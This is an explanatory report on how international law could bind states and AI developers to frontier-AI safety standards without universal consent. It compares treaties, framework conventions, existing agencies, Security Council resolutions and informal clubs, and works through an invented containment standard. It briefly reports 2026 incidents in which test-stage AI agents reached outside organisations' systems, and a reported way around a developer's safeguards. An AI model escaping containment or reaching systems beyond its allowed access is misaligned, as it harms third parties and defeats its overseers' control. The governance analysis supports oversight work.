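# Binding International Safety Standards for Frontier AI Without Universal Consent

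## What it means to bind a state or firm that did not agree

International safety standards are technical rules that governments agree on together and then apply at home. Airlines, shipping companies and banks all follow such rules. Many governments and scientists now want similar standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can pose serious risks to public safety. But international law depends on agreement, and the two governments with the most power over frontier AI have agreed to very little. Anyone designing an international AI body must therefore decide what it could require of a government or company that refused to agree.

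### The consent rule

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. Article 35 sets a stricter test for obligations, which bind an outside state only if the parties intended them to and the state accepts them expressly and in writing.

Under Article 38, a rule that began in a treaty can come to bind other states as custom, once enough of them follow it because they think the law requires it. But custom usually takes years to form, a state that objects from the start can generally stay free of it, and it suits broad principles better than detailed instructions, such as how to build a test lab. Relying on it for frontier AI would be unwise. Lawyers disagree about how much consent should matter when a danger crosses every border, but a new AI body would have to work with Article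 34.

Binding states "without consent" can refer to three situations that the law treats differently. In the first, a state joins the body, accepts a procedure under which a majority can adopt new rules, and later loses a vote. Article 34 does not protect this state, because it is a party to the treaty. It agreed to the procedure that produced the rule it dislikes. How much the body can require of outvoted members depends on what they agreed to, and many treaties give them some way out.

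A state that never joined is in a far stronger position because it has no legal duty to follow the body's rules, however sensible they are and however many members support them. Members can make staying outside harder, for instance by refusing to buy the state's products, but such pressure does not create a legal duty.

Treaties mostly create duties between states. Some international law, such as the law of war crimes, binds individuals directly, but an international standard will normally bind an AI developer only once some state has put it into its own law. A firm in a member state can therefore escape a standard that its government accepted but never enacted. The enacting state need not be the one where the firm has its headquarters. A company from a country outside the treaty must still obey a member state's law when it does business there, so it can be bound by a standard that its own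 government rejected.

### Standards, annexes and home states

Here, a standard is a technical specification that states must apply unless the treaty lets them opt out. A recommended practice is a specification that the body asks, but does not require, states to apply. Both usually appear in a technical annex, the part of a treaty that contains its detailed rules and that members can change more easily than the main text.

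Engineers also use the word "standard" for specifications that nobody has to follow. A study group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, already writes security specifications for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its list of projects on agents grew from eight to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Such specifications can set out how an agent proves its identity or what records it must leave behind, but governments decide who has to comply, who inspects, and what happens to a firm that ignores them.

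The government that matters most is usually that of the developer's home state, whose regulator has legal authority over the developer where it builds and tests its models. In June 2026 the United States used this authority to order the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. No international body could have given that order. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users worldwide for 18 days.

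### Few hosts, many neighbours

The consent rule does little damage when the states that cause a problem also suffer from it, because they have good reason to sign. Frontier AI does not fit that description well. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. These figures are a year old, and computing capacity is only a rough guide to where the leading developers work. Still, by these figures, a treaty joined by every state except the US and China would cover only about a tenth of the capacity.

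The harm spreads beyond the place where the computers are. In 2026, AI agents that leading developers were still testing reached other organisations' systems, including an Australian government portal for health statistics, before customers had access to any of the models involved.

The legal problem is worse when a test goes wrong before the product is sold. A government can write rules for AI products sold on its territory, whoever built them, and the EU and California already have rules for the most capable models. But the test happens in the developer's home state, where a foreign regulator has no inspectors and no powers. Australia, for example, can regulate what a US company sells in Australia, but short of closing its market, it has little say over how that company builds a test environment in San Francisco.

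Rules for sellers have another gap because some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), which lets anyone download and run a copy. The developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece by a defence and technology adviser, notes that Chinese models released this way already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Rules that covered only Western developers would miss all of these models.

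Parliamentarians for Global Action, a cross-party network of legislators, argues that responsibility cannot rest only with the countries that build frontier models, because other countries are putting those models into public services and critical infrastructure with no say over how companies build or release them. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed the network's declaration by 23 November 2026. The signatories want the UN General Assembly to start negotiating a convention.

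### Where governments stood in December 2026

At the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The delegations agree on little beyond AI's importance.

The broadest coalition for oversight formed around Finland and Norway. On 21 September in New York, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. About twenty national leaders signed it at the outset, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, along with the president of the European Commission. By late October, leaders of 11 more countries, including France and Switzerland, had endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.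 The US, China and India did not sign at the launch.

The call proposes mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. It also proposes that governments coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its most ambitious proposal is for UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. This stops short of proposing that they create one, and signing a political declaration does not legally bind a government, so even the signatories remain free to reject any institution that results.

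Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions but leaves much of the detail for later, as the UN's climate convention does. That would suit technical annexes, because members could join a short main text and negotiate test procedures afterwards. Balakrishnan named the ITU as a model for common technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, as a model for oversight. He also thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

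On 28 October, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a small pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, built on a shared list of incident types. He was speaking at an online meeting that Støre and Stubb held for 22 countries and the European Commission. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, participation could stay voluntary, and he advised against an "elaborate new international architecture" at the start. A voluntary pilot now is compatible with a convention later, but it does not solve the consent problem, because the governments with most to report can stay away.

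On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards, meaning rules on how developers keep a model under test from getting out. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, they want developers to start by cutting frontier models off from outside networks, under independent oversight. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. The signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate and want developers to adopt strict containment at once while governments work on something more formal. But the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters days earlier that the bloc's AI Act is sufficient to deal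 with rogue AI systems.

The US government opposes any centralised international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected it at the UN Security Council in September, saying, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand" (quoted in an essay in IPS Journal). His objection has some force against detailed rules written too early, but much less against a duty to report incidents, since incident reports are one of the main ways a regulator would come to understand the technology. The essay proposes giving an international body the expertise and budget it needs.

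President Trump put the objection more broadly, declaring that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, his administration's name for AI.) He offers instead a voluntary accord with six large technology companies, which promised internal monitoring, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The US government is willing to control AI developers itself, as it did very bluntly with its June order to Anthropic, but it objects to anyone else controlling them.

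China's position is less clear. It supports a central role for the UN and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which many developing countries find attractive. At the Security Council, its delegation called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain large powers of trying to keep their lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). When a reporter asked in November about an AI declaration that the US had signed with nine other countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that no one should form closed, exclusive circles, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

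Some Chinese experts have been more specific than their government. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that he opposed slowing AI development. He would rather treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. That is fairly close to what the October letter asks for. But Gong was not speaking for the state, and the official statements do not commit Beijing to obey a rule it voted against or to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese lab.

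### The US-China channel

Meanwhile, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks in September 2026 and agreed to set up a line for major incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would follow by November. In a November speech, Bessent described the line as a way for either side to warn the other promptly. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release.

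Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA points out that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement, which makes it hard to treat as a legal commitment.

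The next round of the US–China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and the two countries were preparing for it through their trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網. As of early December, neither government seems to have published an outcome.

The two main home states are talking to each other, which is good news for any future standard. But so far they have discussed only warnings and shared practices in public. These fall short even of a recommended practice, because no body has written one down and asked states to follow it. Other countries are also not part of the talks, and nothing public about the incident line gives a third state the right to be told of an accident, even one that reaches its own computers.

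### What the UN can and cannot do by vote

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. There were 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) and 42 according to CNews. The draft supports the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and excludes military uses. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The US and the EU objected. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western states particularly disliked the draft's language on sharing technology and on keeping AI from becoming the monopoly of a few companies and countries.

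The vote shows that at least two camps favour a bigger international role in AI but disagree about what that role should be. The European Commission's president signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and the EU objected to the Russian draft, while China and India did the reverse.

It also shows how little a majority can do by itself. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December, but a resolution of this kind is a recommendation. If it passes, the states that voted against it will have no new obligations. A vote binds the states that lose it only where the members agreed beforehand that it would, and the UN's members have not agreed to this on AI governance.

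The General Assembly is scheduled to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, and the Global Dialogue is scheduled to meet in May 2027. Secretary-General António Guterres wants faster progress than UN negotiations usually make. At a conference in Barbados on 23 November, he called on member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

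The record on cybersecurity gives little reason to expect that. According to the Indian Express piece, a UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. The next round of talks broke down over self-defence and the laws of war, and the UN then ran two rival groups in parallel, one backed by Russia and the other by the United States. A permanent body has since taken over, but the norms are still voluntary. The piece concludes that such norms need the main adversaries to take part, and that this kind of process is too slow for AI. Both points seem right, and together they are the best argument for looking for ways to bind states without waiting for all of them to agree. The obvious risk is that a Western club would drive China to build a rival set of standards.

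### The containment standard, an invented example

To make the legal steps easier to follow, suppose an international AI safety body has 60 member states and a 15-seat council. Its containment standard requires developers to run tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks, in isolated environments. It also requires them to report any breach within 72 hours. The body, its council and the standard are all invented. The October letter is the nearest real proposal, but it is not the source of the 72-hour deadline or the numbers of members and seats.

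Sixty members would be a little under a third of the UN's membership and about twice as many countries as had backed the Finnish-Norwegian call by late October, which is ambitious but not absurd. Whether the US and China are among the 60 matters more than the number, because the example works differently with them than without them.

Suppose the council adopts the standard over the objections of a member, State A, which is home to a mid-sized developer. Unless the treaty lets it opt out, State A must now implement the standard on its territory. The standard binds the developer only through State A's law. If State A's parliament never passes the necessary law, State A is in breach of the treaty, but the developer can legally keep testing on a machine with an open internet connection.

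A much larger developer might be based in State B, which never joined. Neither State B nor the company has any duty under the standard, though an AI system that escaped from the company's lab could reach computers in all 60 member states. If the company opens a second lab in State A after State A has passed its law, that lab must follow the containment standard. The lab in State B still need not, so the company can run its riskiest tests there.

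## Choosing where the body's authority comes from

In the invented example, State A has to implement the containment standard because it joined a treaty that lets a council adopt rules by vote. The founders of an AI body could instead sign a framework convention and negotiate the rules afterwards, give new powers to an existing organisation, ask the UN Security Council to impose duties on every country, or form an informal club without a treaty.

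| Route | Who must agree at the start | Whom it can bind later | Who holds a veto | How long it took elsewhere | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty with a rule-making council | Each founding state | Every member, including outvoted ones | Only states to which the treaty gives one | Civil aviation convention: signed 1944, in force 1947 | Written notice, often of a year |
| Framework convention with protocols and annexes | Each member, and again for each protocol | States that ratify the protocol, and outvoted ones where a majority can change an annex | Each state, for itself, at every new protocol | From convention to working protocol: under four years for ozone, about 13 for climate | Written notice, from the protocol or the whole convention |
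| New powers for an existing organisation | The share of members that its charter requires, often two-thirds | All members or only those that accept, depending on the charter | A large enough minority | Enlarging the atomic energy agency's board: approved 1999, still short of acceptances 25 years later | Notice to the whole organisation |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of the Council's 15 members | All UN members | The five permanent members | Under three weeks (resolution 1373); seven months (resolution 1540) | No agreed way |
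| Informal club | The founders | Nobody, in law | Usually every participant | Financial Action Task Force: founded 1989, first recommendations 1990 | It stops taking part |

### A new treaty, or a framework first

Under a new treaty, the founders bargain once over what the council may regulate, who sits on it and how it votes. Each state ratifies the treaty through its own constitutional process, and the council can then make rules for all of them. Governments seldom agree to this because they understand how much power it gives away. Guzman (2011), in *Against Consent*, finds it striking how rarely states give international organisations rule-making power, and how modest that power is when they do. Even the influential World Trade Organization (WTO) works by consensus.

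Even where states have accepted majority decisions, the most powerful member may be able to block them. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer, 2007) gives the example of the International Monetary Fund. Certain amendments to its charter bind every member, including dissenters, once three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the total votes, approve. The United States has more than 15% of the votes, so these amendments cannot pass without its approval. The US and China would probably ask for a similar veto in an AI council.

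The founders could also write a treaty that takes effect only when particular states have joined. Guzman describes an extreme version, the "doomsday" approach, in which the agreement binds nobody unless everybody joins. No state can then stay out and benefit from other states' restraint. But this works only if every state prefers the agreement to no agreement, and the US has made its opposition clear. A treaty that needed US ratification to take effect would give the US a veto over it.

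Framework conventions became popular in environmental law because, as Helfer explains, states often had to start negotiating before scientists knew how serious a problem was or what would fix it, and the science then changed quickly. The same reason applies to AI. States first signed a "shallow" treaty with modest commitments, then added tougher protocols later. Regular conferences of the member states, which *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* describes as essentially "international legislatures", keep such a system going.

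The ozone and climate negotiators both used this model, so it can't be the reason the climate negotiators took so much longer. Replacing a small family of chemicals was much cheaper than cutting fossil fuel use. The US never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate protocol, and Helfer thought it had little chance of slowing climate change unless all the major emitters joined.

A protocol is a new treaty and needs new consent. If the containment standard were in a protocol, State A could stay in the convention and decline to ratify the protocol. Many environmental treaties avoid this problem by letting a majority revise some of the rules for all parties. An AI framework convention would need such a clause in its main text from the start, at least for narrow subjects such as test conditions and incident reports, because otherwise states could still refuse the rules later.

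### New powers for an old organisation

An existing organisation has members, staff and a budget. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argued on these grounds for using the UN's current agencies. He argued against creating a single AI agency, which he expected the UN's divided membership to paralyse. But he mainly had voluntary frameworks in mind, which an agency can usually produce without new powers. Binding rules on AI labs would usually require the members to amend the agency's charter.

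Charters differ on whether an amendment binds members that reject it. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an amendment takes effect for all members once two-thirds of them have accepted it, though a member that objects may leave. At the International Telecommunication Union, amendments apply only between the states that ratify them. Singapore's foreign minister named both organisations as models in September, but only the IAEA's charter would bind a member that rejected an amendment and stayed.

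The other benefits of membership can deter a dissenting state from leaving. A state that quit the telecoms union over AI would lose its say in how countries share radio frequencies. Helfer recommends this kind of bundling, in which a treaty combines duties that help everyone with privileges reserved for members. But a powerful state may give up the whole bundle. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after giving notice. A fight over AI labs could do similar damage to an agency whose other work everyone needs.

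The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions. It warned that governments increasingly prefer to extend existing rules and bodies, and that US policy has been shifting from treaties towards non-binding agreements. The US position in late 2026 fits that description.

### What the Security Council has done

If the UN Security Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows it to order measures that all UN members must carry out. The resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against it. Of the five routes, only this one could legally bind State B, which joined the UN but never the AI body.

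For decades the Council used this power on particular conflicts. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, traces the change to resolution 1373, which the Council adopted unanimously less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution required every UN member to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them a safe haven. The Council took the core of the text from a treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified, and so imposed the treaty's main duties on all 191 UN members. It also created a committee to monitor compliance, which none of the UN's anti-terrorism treaties had.

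Resolution 1540, of April 2004, required all states to keep terrorist groups and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, it took seven months to negotiate, and the small group of states negotiating it caused some consternation among the rest. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records that over a third of all UN members spoke at an open debate the Council held six days before the vote.

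SIPRI reports that most delegations that spoke agreed the subject was important, but most also had reservations about the Council legislating for everyone else. India wrote to the Council the day before the vote that it could not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, also noted concerns about the resolution's content, namely that it would legitimise the weapons some states already had and that it left out duties to disarm.

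Chatham House, the London think tank, treats the two resolutions as exceptions to the Council's normal practice of dealing with particular situations. The Council has legislated again since then, and Musmeci (2023) compares the more recent resolutions with these two. In 2014, for example, the Council required all states to make it a crime to travel abroad to join a terrorist group.

The resolutions clearly got governments to join the treaty on terrorist financing and pass laws, but it is harder to say how much they improved safety. By April 2007, 156 states had joined the treaty, up from four. Helfer also cites a report that states had frozen $147 million linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban by early 2005, though he notes that the figure may be too high. But terrorist attacks continued, and a state can ratify a treaty without enforcing it.

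### Why the veto matters so much for AI

An AI resolution would first have to fall within the Council's authority. Guzman says it would strain credibility for the Council to regulate international banking, because that authority covers only peace and security. AI systems that can break into computer networks are easier to describe as a threat to the peace than banks are. A careful resolution on containment would probably qualify, especially if it copied resolution 1540's focus on dangerous capabilities in private hands.

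The politics would be much harder. Guzman cites a count of 477 Chapter VII resolutions since 1946, only 21 of them from the Cold War. Almost all of the 477 dealt with specific places and, with few exceptions, targeted states that were small, weak or unpopular. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 formally applied to every state, but they placed relatively little burden on the permanent members, and Resolution 1540 did not restrict those members' own weapons.

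A containment resolution would do the opposite, placing most of the burden on the US and China and almost none on most UN members, which have no frontier labs. Either country could veto it. The two might support a narrower resolution, such as one requiring every state to stop criminals from stealing model weights, because it would mainly restrict others. A terrible accident could also change their minds, as the 2001 attacks changed the Council's, but it would be reckless to rely on one.

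Such a resolution would also be hard to keep up to date. Unless the text contains an end date, the Council needs another vote to repeal it, and any permanent member can veto that vote too. Technical rules on AI testing will need frequent changes, so the Council could sensibly impose a general duty to contain dangerous models but should leave the details to another body.

### Clubs that bind nobody

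The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. No treaty backs its recommendations, so it can move quickly, and it relies on pressure, including blacklists, to get countries to follow them. A few governments could start a similar club for AI in months. Singapore's proposed incident-reporting pilot is close to this model.

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI governance to begin with several overlapping institutions sharing the work, and thought treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. They also warned that governments unhappy with one institution could turn to another or build a rival. Nothing since then suggests that treaties have become easy, but the need for some binding rules looks stronger after the escapes of 2026. Koh and Walton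 (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, present the industry's own warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts.

International cooperation in general may also be moving toward clubs. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) looked at competition law, climate change and terrorist financing to see whether states were giving up the consent rule to solve shared problems. He found that international law mostly kept the rule, but governments increasingly went around it by making informal arrangements or acting alone. Consent mattered less in those arrangements, and the states involved often formed a clear hierarchy.

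### Is agreeing to the procedure enough?

Suppose State A's government complains that it never agreed to the containment standard. Legally, the standard still binds it because it consented earlier to the voting procedure. Helfer discusses this argument but still calls rules made this way "nonconsensual". He quotes the German jurist Christian Tomuschat, who calls advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". Tomuschat argues that a state can accept a voting procedure without accepting the substance of everything the majority may later decide.

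The two sides are partly answering different questions. Advance consent explains why State A has a duty, but Helfer is more worried about whether State A will carry it out, since no world police force can make it do so. He describes a participation deficit, when states that matter stay out of a treaty, and a compliance deficit, when members ignore its rules. Binding states to rules they dislike can reduce the participation deficit while making the compliance deficit worse. An outvoted state can try to renegotiate, escape the rule or leave, but Helfer thinks it will most plausibly just not comply.

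Guzman accepts that risk. If every affected state must agree, he argues, only changes that benefit all of them can pass, and reforms that would greatly help most states fail because a few would lose. High compliance is worth little if the rules are weak, while the ban on war crimes is worth having if it prevents some of them, even though compliance is very imperfect. Consent does not guarantee obedience anyway. Developing countries accepted the WTO's intellectual property rules as a condition of membership, and getting them to comply has been a major problem. Guzman proposes only that states give more weight to the non-binding rules that international organisations and tribunals produce, not that they create a world legislature.

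The objection from sovereignty is that a state agrees in advance to rules it has not seen. This objection is stronger for AI than for most subjects, because a government that ratifies in 2027 cannot know what its council will be regulating in 2040. The founders can respond by limiting the council's authority. A council with authority over test conditions and incident reports has much less room to surprise its members than one with authority over "AI safety". The founders could also make the council's powers expire unless members renew them every few years, but requiring unanimous renewal would give each member a veto again.

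Critics also worry about democratic control, because a parliament votes on the treaty once and diplomats and technical experts make the rules after that. Helfer counts review by domestic institutions among the real benefits of consent, and says that worries about accountability are more serious where states have not formally agreed to a rule. State A's parliament still votes on the law that binds its developers, which partly answers the worry, but it has less control than it would in a free vote because refusing would break the treaty.

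Requiring consent also has a democratic problem. If a model escapes from a lab in one country and damages hospitals elsewhere, the people harmed had no vote on how that country regulated the lab. Leaving the decision to that country protects its electorate's control at the expense of all the others. This doesn't prove that an international council should decide. Krisch has some sympathy for the case for binding states without consent, but he calls it one-sided because it ignores arguments about where decisions should be made. Those arguments seem weaker for containment, where failures cross borders within minutes, than for rules on what chatbots may tell children.

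The last objection is that majority rule amounts to domination by powerful states. Resolution 1373 gives this objection some support, because American officials promoted the resolution as a way to export US counterterrorism law to the world, though Helfer suspects they exaggerated. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, note Krisch's concern that informal institutions point towards more hierarchical government.

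But formal consent has never protected weak states very well. Krisch describes it as a merely formal protection of equality. Helfer mentions that the European Union required poor countries to ratify 27 agreements to receive certain tariff preferences, and each ratification counted as voluntary. If the realistic alternative to a council is a group of rich countries that sets the rules and pressures everyone else, a small state is probably better off with a seat and a vote. This reply fails if the council reserves its seats or vetoes for powerful states.

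### When an outvoted state is likely to comply

Helfer uses game theory to work out when attempts to bind reluctant states will succeed. In a "stag hunt", hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a hare, the others would do better to hunt hares too. Some scholars think that freezing terrorist money works like this, because one country's refusal can spoil everyone's efforts. Once all countries take part, none gains by leaving, so a binding rule mainly assures each country that the others will do their part.

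In a "weakest link" game, the least careful participant sets the level of safety for everyone, as when hijackers look for the airport with the worst security. Some states fail because they lack money or skill, so a binding rule works better with technical help. The Council's counterterrorism committee ended up providing such help, though resolution 1373 had not assigned it that task. The hardest case is the "prisoners' dilemma", in which each state does best by breaking the rule while the others keep it. Helfer puts global environmental problems in this group. A vote does not change the temptation to cheat, so states also need rewards or pressure to comply.

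Containment looks like a mixture of the last two. The least secure lab can endanger everyone, and a government with little expertise may need help inspecting its developers. But a developer that skips a month of isolated testing may release its model before its rivals, and its home state may be willing to ignore this. Reporting a breach is also embarrassing. An AI body should therefore expect some outvoted members to cheat, even if its legal authority is sound.

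### Leaving the treaty

A state that can neither change a rule nor live with it may withdraw, and most treaties set out how. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention bars members from leaving unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A member leaving on either ground must give at least 12 months' notice. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and Helfer describes the legal position as unsettled. He also thinks a state is highly unlikely to give up UN membership to escape a resolution.

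Leaving other treaties is more realistic. Canada gave notice that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its target, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. These cases suggest that the states most inclined to leave a treaty are those whose behaviour it most needs to change.

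The notice period is therefore an important choice for an AI treaty. State A could leave before the containment standard took effect if the period were a month, but might never join if it were five years. A year seems a reasonable compromise, though developers can release several generations of models in that time. Under the Vienna Convention, leaving does not cancel obligations that a state incurred while it was a member. If State A's developer had a breach the week before withdrawal, State A would still have to answer for failing to report it.

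### What each route would need for the containment standard

The new treaty would need ratification by 60 states, and its text would have to give the 15-seat council authority over dangerous-capability tests and breach reports. That would be enough to bind State A, but no wording can make the treaty bind State B. Under a framework convention, members would need either a separate containment protocol, which State A could refuse, or a clause in the original text that lets a majority add the standard to an annex.

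If the atomic energy agency took on the job, its members would probably need to amend its statute first. Two-thirds of them would have to accept the change through their own constitutional processes, and its last attempt at a much smaller reform shows how long that can take. The agency would also have to hire people who understand AI labs, since its nuclear inspectors do not.

The Security Council could require State B to isolate dangerous tests if it found that uncontained tests threaten the peace. The resolution would need nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The AI body would then keep the technical details up to date. This route is unavailable for now if State B is a permanent member or a close ally of one.

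A club could adopt the 72-hour reporting rule first, since governments can exchange incident reports without a treaty. State A could ignore the rule without breaking international law. The club would still be a useful start while the founders negotiate the treaty, because they would learn which reports are worth having before making any compulsory.

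## Adopting a standard: votes, waiting periods and blocking minorities

Suppose the founders choose a new treaty that gives the 15-seat council authority over dangerous-capability tests. The treaty must also say how many votes adopt a standard, how long members then have to object, and what number or weight of objecting states stops the standard from taking effect for anyone. Lawyers call that last threshold a blocking minority, although in aviation it is a majority. The aviation, shipping and ozone treaties all have working procedures, but they differ widely in how they treat an outvoted state.

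### Aviation: a small council decides

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has 193 member states, but a Council of 36 of them makes its technical rules. All the members elect the Council every three years. The rules are in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO.

Article 54 of the convention has the Council adopt standards, and Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the Council, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)545* (2022). ICAO then sends the text to every member. The rule takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council decides, unless a majority of all members register their disapproval first, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022). So 24 states, two-thirds of the Council, can adopt a rule for all 193 members, and blocking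 it requires 97 members to object before it takes effect. No annex seems ever to have been blocked this way.

Governments accept these lopsided voting rules partly because a member that cannot comply with a standard may notify ICAO that its own rules differ. They also accept them partly because the convention requires members to elect to the council the states that matter most in air transport, along with others that keep every region represented, so a rule that all the big aviation powers oppose is unlikely to get 24 votes. If members elected an AI council purely by region, ten states with no frontier developers could adopt a containment standard for the few that have them.

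The Council usually sets a later date on which states must start applying a new rule. Most of a package planned for early 2022 was to apply from November 2022, but its new rules on aircraft registration certificates were to apply from November 2026. An AI council could do the same, settling the law quickly while giving developers longer to build secure test facilities.

### Shipping: silence counts as acceptance

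The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, started with a stricter rule. Amendments to its early treaties took effect only when a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted them. The IMO's *Conventions* reports that governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, between 1966 and 1973. None received enough acceptances to take effect, so in 1974 governments had to write a new convention that included them.

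The governments had voted for these changes, so opposition was probably not the main problem. Accepting an amendment takes work at home, and a busy ministry can always leave it until next year. The 1974 convention therefore introduced tacit acceptance, under which a state's silence by a deadline counts as its acceptance. Article VIII, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces, sets out the steps:

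1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the debate.
2. The Maritime Safety Committee, which every SOLAS party may join for this purpose, adopts it by two-thirds of those present and voting. At least a third of the parties must be in the room.
3. The parties have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if two-thirds of those voting choose it.
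4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that did not object.

A state that objects is not bound by the amendment, but other parties need not recognise its ships' safety certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Ships carry these certificates from the state whose flag they fly, and other parties normally have to recognise them. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year without losing this recognition, or for longer if the committee allows it when adopting the amendment.

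In the containment example, State A could object and its developer could go on testing as before. But other members could refuse to accept State A's certificate that the developer's tests were properly isolated. This refusal would hurt more if anyone selling or running a model needed such a certificate, as a ship needs one to trade.

Tacit acceptance applies only to the technical parts of SOLAS. Changes to the main articles still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and they bind only the states that accept them. According to the IMO, technical amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. This mostly shows that the rule overcomes delay, as it was not designed to bind a government that actively refuses.

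### Ozone: no escape for the outvoted

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further. Article 2(9) lets the parties "adjust" how far and how fast they must cut the chemicals already on its lists. They must first try to reach consensus. As a last resort, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries to which the protocol gives extra time and a majority of the other countries. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. It binds all of them, and a party that objects can escape it only by leaving the protocol.

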